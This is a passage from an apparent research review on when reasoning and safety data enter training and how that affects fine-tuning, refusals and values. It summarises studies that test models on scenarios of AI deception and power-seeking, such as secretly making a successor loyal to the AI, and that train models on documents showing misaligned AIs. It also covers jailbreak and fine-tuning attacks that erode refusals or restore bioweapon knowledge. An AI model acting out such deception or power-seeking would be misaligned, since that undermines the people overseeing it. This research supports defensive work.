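The three averages aren't directly comparable. The fine-tuned models took harder tests than the base models, so the drop from the first column to the second doesn't mean a model got worse. The last column covers the same tests as the second except instruction following, but weights them differently. The gap between the top and bottom rows grew from about 11 points to 21 when the tests changed, and was about 19 after reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence for Akter and colleagues' claim that post-training amplifies the early advantage, but the final gap is very large. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians,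 the model with early reasoning data scored 45.2 and the one without it scored 12.3.

Part of the gap may come from damage to the weaker model. Its average on MMLU and a harder version, MMLU-Pro, fell from 47.1 before post-training to 38.9 afterwards, while the other model's rose from 54.5 to 64.9. The prompts differed between stages, but fine-tuning on long solutions seems to have disrupted the model that had not previously been trained on any.

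Akter and colleagues also conclude that later training can't compensate for missing early data, because doubling the fine-tuning data raised the weaker model's average only to 34.0. They report this as a gain of 7.4 points, but their starting figure of 26.6 appears to average over three different fine-tuning sets. Against the matching figure of 29.9, the gain is 4.1 points. Either way, doubling a fine-tuning set is a modest test when the other models were trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. They didn't test a mid-training stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens, which would be a fairer comparison.

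The combined set's 4.3-point lead over the large set after fine-tuning may come from repetition. The combined set includes the small set, which was also the fine-tuning data, so the model trained on it had already seen that material. Akter and colleagues interpret the lead as a hidden benefit of high-quality data, but their design can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The Olmo 3 trials come closer to testing how an annealing blend affects later training, but they don't settle the question. Ettinger and colleagues measured the gains from instructions and reasoning traces on base models. The later blends that did better after brief fine-tuning also differed in many other data sources.

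### When more training makes fine-tuning harder

Long base training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier open model, on human preference data. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. They call this decline "catastrophic overtraining", and did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

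The checkpoints came from a single run, so the later ones also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models trained on more tokens, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the extra learning. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern.

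Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining more to the decay of the learning rate than to the number of tokens. If the loss around a minimum has curvature $\lambda$ in some direction, a gradient step at rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\eta\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle there. Lowering the rate raises this limit, which they argue lets the model move into sharper regions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss more.

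In two models trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, SmolLM3 and Apertus 8B, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Developers often change the blend when the decay begins, so the new data could contribute to these increases. Decay also cannot easily explain all of the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, which all finished at a learning rate of zero and still became more fragile with more tokens. But a longer cosine run spends more steps at low rates, so the two groups' explanations may be compatible.

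Developers can also reduce the damage by fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. When Rofin and colleagues trained four 1-billion-parameter models to the same fine-tuning loss, the models kept more of their general ability at lower learning rates.

### Skipping the decay

If annealing makes a model fragile, a developer might do better to leave it out. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* tests this on the OLMo 2 pretraining and mid-training data, using a range of fine-tuning learning rates. The scores below are differences in points from the best schedule with any decay, chosen separately for each column.

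| Pretraining rate | Mid-training rate | 1B, before SFT | 1B, after SFT | 8B, before SFT | 8B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | −0.1 | +0.8 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Constant | Falls to zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Cosine, to a tenth of peak | Constant | −2.4 | −2.9 | −8.0 | −3.5 |
| Cosine, to a tenth of peak | Falls to zero | −3.1 | −3.7 | −10.1 | −4.1 |

Annealing during mid-training raised the larger model's score by 2.1 points before fine-tuning but lowered it by 2.5 points afterwards. The cosine runs did badly at both stages, so fragility is probably not their main problem. They may have learned less from the blend because their learning rate was already low when it began.

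The final scores average only three tests, which cover instruction following, general knowledge and truthfulness. They don't measure long reasoning or refusals, and the models didn't go through reinforcement learning. A lead of about one point on three tests is a reason to try a constant rate, but not to abandon annealing.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared learning-rate decays of different lengths in 60-million-parameter models. A decay over 20% of training gave the lowest base loss, while one over 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best balance between learning a new task and retaining old ones. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that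 still work well after small changes, but takes roughly twice the compute per step.

Using the method only in mid-training keeps that drawback small. Watts and colleagues mid-trained OLMo 2 1B on 50 billion tokens with and without the method. After fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset, the model trained with it lost 31% less benchmark performance than the one trained with the standard recipe. The method also reduced the damage from compressing the weights to 4 bits each by 40%.

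Their approximation for forgetting also helps to reconcile these results with those of Liu and colleagues. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction, then for small moves

$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

A blend that resembles the fine-tuning data should reduce how far the weights have to move during fine-tuning, while a long learning-rate decay tends to increase the curvature of the loss. An annealing blend does both, so it could make a model easier or harder to fine-tune, depending on which effect is larger. Changing the data and the schedule separately would show which one is responsible.

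### Base models that already act like assistants

Researchers usually measure post-training by comparing the finished assistant with its base model. These results complicate that comparison, because a base model trained on millions of instructions, answers and reasoning traces has already learned much of what an assistant does. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, the base model trained on both reasoning sets averaged 72.4 on mathematics before any post-training, compared with 47.2 for the model trained without them.

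If a developer fine-tunes both of those models and reports only the improvement over each base, the comparison leaves out what the model with early reasoning data had already gained. Base scores can also fail to show a benefit. In *OctoThinker*, models trained on the two collections of web mathematics differed much more after reinforcement learning than before it.

A fairer account needs four scores on the same tests, with and without the blend, before and after identical post-training. If $S_{b,p}$ is the score, with $b=1$ for the blend and $p=1$ for post-training, then

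$$I=(S_{1,1}-S_{1,0})-(S_{0,1}-S_{0,0})$$

is the extra gain that post-training makes because of the blend. The blend's immediate effect is $S_{1,0}-S_{0,0}$. *OctoThinker* comes close to this design, but the researchers showed worked examples in the prompt when testing base models and left them out after reinforcement learning. Some of the measured change could therefore come from the prompt.

The same problem affects safety research that uses a base model as an untrained control. If the base model's blend included refusals or conversations with an assistant, the control has already received some of the training under study.

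## Models trained from scratch with safety data at different stages

Researchers who train every model from scratch know what data the control model was trained on, and they can add the same safety data at different points in otherwise matching runs. Four recent papers report such experiments on models of 1.7 to 6.9 billion parameters. The papers differ on how late safety data can be introduced, partly because some measure refusals and others measure values or knowledge.

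### Documents about how AIs behave

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on it might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI, then behave that way when a prompt describes it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They tested it by training 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data about AI differed.

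The researchers trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on a 50-billion-token mid-training blend. The blend was nearly all web text, half of it long documents, with 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. For this stage they raised the learning rate back to three-quarters of its original peak, then lowered it to zero.

To test behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 scenarios based on texts about AI safety, each with two possible actions. In one, the model being tested is designing its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' official goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

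For each of the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation acts well, and about as many in which it acts badly. The documents include news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. OpenAI later reused them in its own trial. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

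In the main runs, synthetic documents made up about 1% of both pretraining and mid-training. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, followed by preference training. The table gives misalignment rates in per cent. The last two columns cover the article scenarios, first with no system prompt and then with one that describes the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

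| Documents added | Synthetic tokens | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After post-training | After post-training, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| None, and text about AI removed | 0 | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 27.7 |
| Aligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Aligned, in mid-training | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
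| Aligned, in an extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned, in mid-training | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned, in an extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

The unmodified base model's rate of 45% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the test presents the options in both orders. The baseline therefore shows little preference either way. Guessing can't explain the fall to 9% with aligned documents, or the rise to 73.5% when misaligned ones came last.

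The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook scenarios shows that the model did more than memorise answers to particular situations. But Claude wrote both sets of scenarios, in the same format and about the same kinds of danger, so the result doesn't show how the model would behave in very different settings. Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of stories about admirable AIs or other virtuous characters, which had much less effect. They suspect that the scenario documents worked better because they resemble the test, or because many of the tokens in stories are about plot.

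Removing text about AI was also less effective than adding aligned documents. A keyword filter removed 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of mid-training documents, and the misalignment rate fell to 31%. Combining the filter with aligned documents throughout gave a rate of 4.2% before post-training but 15.6% afterwards, slightly worse than the aligned documents alone.

### The same documents in a blend and in an extra stage

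The two late placements allow a rare direct comparison between changing the mid-training blend and adding a stage to a finished base model. Both used the same 500 million tokens of synthetic documents, about a tenth of what the "throughout" models received. One spread the documents across mid-training. The other left mid-training unchanged and added a final stage of 1 billion tokens, half synthetic documents and half replay.

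Before post-training, aligned documents worked better when added late, in either placement, than when inserted throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout had the lowest rate, 13.2%, compared with 15.2% for the extra stage and 24.2% for the blend. The unmodified model's rate was 34.9%, so the extra stage kept about nine-tenths of the benefit of insertion throughout, and the blend kept about half. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the blend kept about four-fifths.

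Tice and colleagues conclude that mid-training alone provides most of the benefit. This holds for the base models, but after post-training, whether it holds depends on the prompt.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain why the extra stage did better. It had the same peak and fell to zero along the same curve in both stages, so the model trained on the synthetic documents at about the same average rate. But the documents were much more concentrated in the extra stage, where an average batch contained about 2.1 million synthetic tokens, compared with about 42,000 in mid-training. They also came later, with no other stage before post-training.

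Studies that add safety documents to a finished model may therefore overestimate the effect of the same documents in an annealing blend. This evidence comes from a single comparison, which lacks a control model given the extra stage with only replay data. Such a control would probably not change the conclusion much, because the extra stage raised or lowered the misalignment rate depending on which documents it contained.

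Models trained on misaligned documents at a late stage still had a higher misalignment rate after post-training than the unmodified model, at about 45%. The model trained on them throughout ended at 26.9%, lower than the unmodified model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But they could not explain why this model's misalignment rate dropped early in mid-training, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents.

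### How much the result is worth

Post-training made all three models with aligned documents worse, especially the two with late placements, where the documents had worked best before post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the safety data. Their post-training examples were mostly about users asking for toxic or dangerous material, while the test is about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power. Examples closer to the test might preserve more of the gain, and might also help the unmodified model catch up.

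Ordinary open assistants also do well on this test. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, the same as the model with the extra stage. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, OLMo 2 scored 7.7%, lower than any model in the table. These models trained on much more data and are more capable, so the comparison doesn't show what caused their low scores, but it suggests that a model can score low without special documents.

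The average score on seven capability benchmarks after post-training was 49% for the unmodified model, 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with either late placement. Losses on individual benchmarks were erratic. Inserting aligned documents throughout lowered scores by 11 points on both ARC Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), while the late placements lowered MMLU scores by 6 points. The MMLU loss nearly disappeared when the researchers put the same documents into models trained on filtered data. The model with misaligned documents throughout lost 12 points on PIQA, so the aligned content is unlikely to have caused the 11-point drop there.

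Repeated runs could show which losses are real, but each model costs about $35,000 to train, and Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind. The standard errors they report, mostly 1 or 2 points, cover variation between prompts but not between training runs with different random seeds, which might be larger. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap between 45% and 9%, but it could explain the gap between 13.2% and 15.2%.

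Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task with tools, which these models are too weak to attempt. Tice and colleagues tested whether alignment pretraining protects against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it misbehave much more broadly. They found that it did not.

### Starting safety data at 0%, 20% or 60%

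Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) focused on harmful requests rather than an AI's own aims. In *Safety Pretraining*, they introduced several ways to use harmful web pages instead of just deleting them. They rewrote pages to keep the useful facts but explain the danger, and turned the worst material into requests paired with refusals. They also scattered a special tag through harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the tag when its own output was becoming harmful.

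They applied these methods from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested later starts. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three switched from data that a classifier had judged safe to data with the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of the run. The fourth was trained only on the safe data.

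The best point to start adding safety data depended on how tokens were selected during generation. Ordinary sampling draws each token from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to lead to the harm tag. Sam and colleagues report attack success rates only in graphs, so the table lists the starting points that gave the safest results.

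| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing harmful text | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful requests after further tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Requests with an optimised jailbreak string | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Starting at 0% probably helps SafeBeam because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. A simple classifier applied to the network's final layer could separate safe from harmful text more accurately when the interventions began earlier, especially if they included tags. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts before safety rules, but they don't test this explanation.

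Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, which is a common problem in practice. For the third row, the researchers trained the finished assistants for one pass through the GSM8K mathematics problems and tested them again. Refusals held up best under ordinary sampling when safety data started at around 20%, and starting at 0% also did well. These runs therefore give developers who expect customers to fine-tune a model little reason to wait until 60%.

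The models differ in how much modified data they were trained on, as well as when it was introduced. Starting at 0% gives 600 billion tokens of training on modified data, compared with 480 billion for 20% and 240 billion for 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more modified data did not always make the model safer, so the amount can't explain everything. But a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when it is introduced. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require runs that introduce the same number of modified-data tokens at different points in training.

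Even the latest start leaves safety data in the last 40% of training, a much larger share than most annealing blends cover, and every intervention continued to the end of the run. The experiment therefore didn't test stopping safety data early or adding them only as the learning rate approaches zero. It provides better evidence for starting safety data after the first fifth of training than for delaying them until the last twentieth.

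The interventions did not obviously reduce capability. The average score over seven benchmarks was 37.2% when they started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe data only. Most of the gap between the 0% model and the safe-only model comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where they scored 12.7% and 6.0% respectively. Rewritten pages may preserve facts that a safe-only dataset leaves out.

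### A persona from the first token

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of data more carefully. Their method gives the model a consistent speaker, or persona, long before post-training. They wrote a constitution describing the persona's values, then had a language model use it to write short first-person comments on web documents. The comments average 53 tokens and appear in about 10% of the documents, half of which were chosen for harmful content and half at random. They add only 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55%, to the data.

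The largest models have 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One group of runs compares three placements:

- In the token-zero model, the comments appear throughout pretraining.
- The mid-training model first reads the documents without comments. It sees them again with comments in the final cooldown, but the loss then counts only the comments.
- The combined model gets the comments in both places, so it sees each one twice.

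The first two models learn from the same tokens in a different order, so comparing them is the cleanest test of timing among the four papers. Minder and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the persona's style.

Early comments had a much larger effect on values. The token-zero and combined models did best on a multiple-choice test of the constitution, and the token-zero model beat the mid-training model by 14 points on the harder questions. The researchers also tested the models on AIRiskDilemmas, a set of moral dilemmas that they had not targeted in training. The token-zero model chose the risky option 19 points less often than the mid-training model and 18 points less often than an untreated model, so adding comments in mid-training brought no benefit on the dilemmas.

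The models ranked differently on jailbreaks. All three placements lowered the average attack success rate across eight tests, but the mid-training and combined models resisted attacks better than the token-zero model. Minder and colleagues think that recent exposure to the comments may strengthen the refusals that post-training teaches. A developer who cares only about refusals could apparently wait until mid-training to add the comments. The combined model did well on both values and refusals, but it saw twice as many comments, so its results don't isolate the effect of placement.

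The token-zero model's advantage on values depends on post-training that matches the persona. When Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the original answers to the same prompts, rather than answers in the persona's style, its advantage on the dilemmas mostly disappeared. They call the link between the persona and the later assistant "persona binding". In one test of it, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The token-zero model still cited those articles about 21% as often as it otherwise would, while the untreated model never did, so some of what the token-zero model learned in pretraining carried over to the assistant without being repeated in fine-tuning.

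Refusals were fragile regardless of where the comments had been placed. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%, depending on the model. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. Even without those examples, the token-zero and combined models kept their lead on values, though their scores fell.

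Minder and colleagues found the same split in a second experiment, in which they suppressed the direction in the network's internal activity associated with refusal. All the models became easy to jailbreak, and those trained on the comments lost the most resistance. But the token-zero and combined models still made better choices than the others on the dilemmas.

The larger mid-training models also showed a small drop in capability, which the smaller models did not show. The drop could be due to chance, or the models could have less capacity left for facts. Generating the comments takes extra computation, since a 35-billion-parameter model has to process millions of documents.

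An important weakness in the evidence for early placement is that in smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the token-zero model beat the mid-training model on the dilemmas by only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues take the larger gap in the bigger models as a sign that early alignment matters more at scale. That may be right, but they tested only two scales, changed model size and the amount of data together, and report a single training run of each kind. They also measured values by comparing the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

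### Keeping dangerous biology out

A developer can also remove material from pretraining, but does the filter still work if the annealing blend contains what it removed? *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Like the models in *Alignment Pretraining*, its models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion in a later stage. The two papers share the same unfiltered pretraining run.

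The 50-billion-token annealing blend was 50% fresh web text, 23% scientific papers, 17% FLAN instructions, 7% Wikipedia and 3% Stack Exchange, with a trace of synthetic science conversations. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than OLMo 2 had, so that the unfiltered model would know enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference.

They used two filters. The stricter one removed every document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which took out 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the annealing blend. The other ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those it labeled harmless. The table gives accuracy on two versions of WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and an average over four general benchmarks. Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio.

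| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

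The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. Their higher scores with the options shown may partly reflect clues in the answers, although the researchers had removed the questions easiest to guess. General ability hardly changed. The choice of filter at each stage also made little difference, so a developer could use the more selective filter at both stages and keep more ordinary biology data.

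All four filtered models used some filter in both stages, so the results can't show how much filtering only pretraining or only annealing would achieve. Filtering only the pretraining data would probably be a poor safeguard. A more lenient version of the classifier flagged 0.9% of pretraining documents but 2.0% of those in the annealing blend, which has more scientific papers. Judging by average document lengths, the flagged part of the annealing blend would total between 0.7 and 1 billion tokens, enough to teach a model much of what the pretraining filter had removed.

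O'Brien and colleagues released the filtered checkpoints from before annealing, so someone could do the missing run by continuing to train one of them on the unfiltered blend. The last 50 billion tokens should take only around 1,400 processor-hours, since a full training run took about 15,600.

In tests of whether an attacker could restore the dangerous knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology papers. Earlier safeguards added in post-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so the filter offers little protection if a model can search for the missing facts.

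Adding false information late was much less successful. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the annealing blend of filtered models. They hoped to make the correct facts harder to learn, but the documents gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the WMDP-Bio score. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. They also think that changing each paper separately did not produce a coherent set of false beliefs.

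### Where late placement is enough

Safety data added late in training seem to be enough for refusals. At equal doses, comments placed in mid-training protected against jailbreaks at least as well as comments spread throughout training. Sam and colleagues found loosely similar results. Under ordinary sampling, they often got better results by introducing safety data later than at 0% of training, but they did not test a start as late as annealing. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, early safety data did not clearly protect refusals against later fine-tuning. Repeating a few thousand safety examples during that fine-tuning protected refusals far more.

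A clean final stage can't make up for dangerous knowledge that a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. They found that *Safety Pretraining* models trained on filtered data did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than those trained on unfiltered data. The weaker effect of filtering in *Alignment Pretraining* also fits their proposal, although removing text about AI still helped somewhat in that study.

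The papers disagree mainly about values. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a short final stage, while Minder and colleagues got no benefit on moral dilemmas from late comments. One likely reason is that Tice and colleagues' training data was closer to their test. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* show AIs facing the same kinds of choices as the test. The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* respond to ordinary web pages, and a model has to extend their values to situations they never mention. Late training may work well for teaching a model what to do in familiar situations but poorly for teaching principles that apply elsewhere.

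The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. One used half a billion tokens of documents about AIs and the other used 2.7 billion tokens of first-person comments, and only the second matched its post-training to the earlier data. Neither included reinforcement learning. Both groups have released their models, so part of the disagreement could be resolved without training new ones. If the *Alignment Pretraining* model with the extra stage also did well on AIRiskDilemmas, it would have learned more from its late documents than the answers to a familiar kind of question.

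## Safety and general reasoning taught together

Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals in commercial developers' models too. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on GSM8K math problems alone made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct substantially less safe. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by teaching safety and general tasks in one blend, with the same reasoning steps for both. They hope later training on ordinary tasks will then preserve the habits that make a model refuse harmful requests.

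They started from finished base models, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and two small Llama models, so their training was an extra stage rather than a change to an annealing blend.

### Building the data

The blend starts from about 185,000 prompts in eleven public datasets. Some datasets cover general instructions and mathematics, and others cover harmful requests. About 23% of the prompts are unsafe, and a quarter of those hide the request in a jailbreak such as a role-play. Each prompt comes with a reference answer, a document of relevant facts and an analysis of the consequences of answering. The pipeline has four steps:

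1. The base model uses this material to write a structured document with seven fixed fields.
2. The same model uses the document to write a reasoning trace and an answer. The trace covers the user's intent, the relevant knowledge and the consequences in ordinary prose.
3. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks each candidate against a rubric and scores it from 1 to 5. The researchers keep the best candidate that passes and scores at least 4. If none does, they sample again, for up to three rounds.
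4. They shuffle the documents and reasoning traces together and train the base model to predict every token, including those in the user's prompt.

The table summarises the documents that the base model wrote for a harmless prompt and a harmful one.

| Field | "Recommend three practices for reducing food waste" | "How do I give someone bruises?" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recommend three household practices | The user wants to injure another person |
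| Core goal | Give advice that people can follow | The aim is to enable physical harm |
| Relevant knowledge | Meal planning, proper storage, use of leftovers | Injuring someone without consent is a crime almost everywhere |
| Key constraints | Keep the advice practical and simple | Instructions would violate the victim's rights |
| Possible consequences | Lower bills and less waste | Someone could get hurt |
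| Best feasible path | Explain the three practices | Decline, and offer help with stage make-up or a medical question |
| Verification | Compare with advice from public bodies | Check that the reply contains no instructions |

Much of the content in the data that Zhao and colleagues call self-generated comes from the reference material. For both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a knowledge field almost identical to the base model's, so both models evidently copied the supplied facts. The base model's document on bruises also mentions a fictional framing, although the prompt is a plain question.

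For the 4-billion-parameter model, the blend has about 198 million tokens, a little over half of them in chat format. One pass takes roughly 1,010 steps at a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. The blend has no web text for replay, so the stage in some ways resembles a large round of supervised fine-tuning. In a 100-billion-token annealing blend like Olmo 3's, the same data would make up 0.2% of the tokens.

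### Scores before fine-tuning

The researchers tested the models on nine safety benchmarks and nine general ones. Their main averages leave out two benchmarks from each group because those four come from the same datasets as some of the training prompts.

| Parameters | ASR, base | ASR, mid-trained | General score, base | General score, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.4 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
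| 4 billion | 34.1 | 6.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 4.9 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

The smallest model's general score nearly doubled, but like the smallest OLMo 2, it probably learned more about how to answer than about the subjects. Before mid-training, it scored 23.7% on HellaSwag, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The test used a system prompt that asks an assistant to think before responding, which is unfamiliar to a base model. Qwen's developers normally include worked examples when they test base models, such as five for MMLU, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). They had already trained the models on about 5 trillion tokens in a reasoning stage, with more science, code and synthetic data and a faster learning-rate decay, so another 200 million tokens are unlikely to have added much knowledge.

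Ordinary fine-tuning produces much of the same gain. Models without this mid-training had general scores of 60.0, 68.1 and 78.3 after fine-tuning on 9,000 examples with reasoning written by Sonnet, half of them about safety. Only the 4-billion-parameter model did clearly better with mid-training alone than with fine-tuning alone. For Llama-3.2-1B, all of the improvement in the general average came from two open-ended tests, while its MMLU and HellaSwag scores stayed at or below chance.

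Learning the chat format probably doesn't explain the safety gain, because a base model's poor formatting tends to make it look safer than it is.

### Fine-tuning on general data alone

A more useful test is whether the safety gain survives fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 9,000 examples, which were all safety data, an even mixture of safety and general data, or all general data. They compared their method with two baselines that were only fine-tuned, one on Sonnet's reasoning and one on the base model's own. For two more baselines, they trained Qwen3 on data from *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining* before fine-tuning it. Each cell below gives the ASR after safety-only, mixed and general-only fine-tuning, in that order.

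| Before fine-tuning | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Sonnet's reasoning in SFT) | 8.0 / 17.2 / 37.3 | 26.8 / 22.8 / 29.1 | 7.0 / 10.5 / 20.4 |
| Nothing (own reasoning in SFT) | 18.7 / 17.2 / 26.3 | 9.9 / 10.8 / 13.6 | 9.2 / 12.6 / 11.6 |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 9.2 / 12.4 / 37.1 | 4.8 / 7.7 / 17.3 | 4.0 / 5.0 / 15.9 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* data | 9.5 / 12.3 / 28.0 | 6.0 / 7.3 / 14.5 | 4.5 / 4.6 / 18.0 |
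| Safety mid-training | 7.4 / 8.9 / 11.2 | 4.5 / 5.5 / 7.6 | 3.1 / 3.4 / 5.1 |

Safety mid-training gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in every column, and fine-tuning on general data alone instead of mixed data raised the ASR by only about 2 points. After general-only fine-tuning, safety mid-training also gave the highest general scores (61.7, 74.9 and 78.2), but by no more than a point.

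The paper reports that mid-training cut ASR by 70–75% under general-only fine-tuning, relative to the baseline trained on Sonnet's reasoning. Relative to the baseline trained on the model's own reasoning, the cut was 44–57%. That second comparison is still uneven, because the mid-trained models wrote their own fine-tuning examples, which may have been better. Mid-training also helped when mid-trained and untreated models were both fine-tuned on Sonnet's examples, lowering average ASR across the three mixtures by 43%, 64% and 47%, in order of model size.

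The "general-only" data in this experiment still teach some safety. The examples follow the same reasoning pattern as the mid-training data, and their system prompt calls for a "helpful and safe" assistant that considers consequences. When someone asked one fine-tuned model for a line from a film, it first noted that the request raised no safety concerns. Even the untreated models became safer after general-only fine-tuning on their own reasoning, with ASR falling from 34.1% to 13.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 25.4% to 11.6% for the largest.

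All four general datasets in the fine-tuning mixture are also in the mid-training pool. Under Watts and colleagues' approximation, this similarity between the two stages' data should reduce forgetting, which could explain much of the retention even if safety and general reasoning have no deep link.

The other baselines didn't have this advantage. Their mid-training data looked quite different from their fine-tuning examples, which a safety-mid-trained model had written. They also used batches of 16 examples instead of 64, which meant about four times as many updates and more opportunity for general data to erode refusals. Because the researchers added the data to finished Qwen3 models, the results provide little evidence about using *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining* from the start of training.

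Mid-training data written by Sonnet also held up less well, although it used the same seven fields. On the seven main safety tests, ASR rose from 10.9%, 9.2% and 5.8% after mixed fine-tuning to 21.3%, 16.2% and 9.9% after general-only fine-tuning (calculated from the paper's detailed scores). The shared structure alone is evidently not enough to make safety last.

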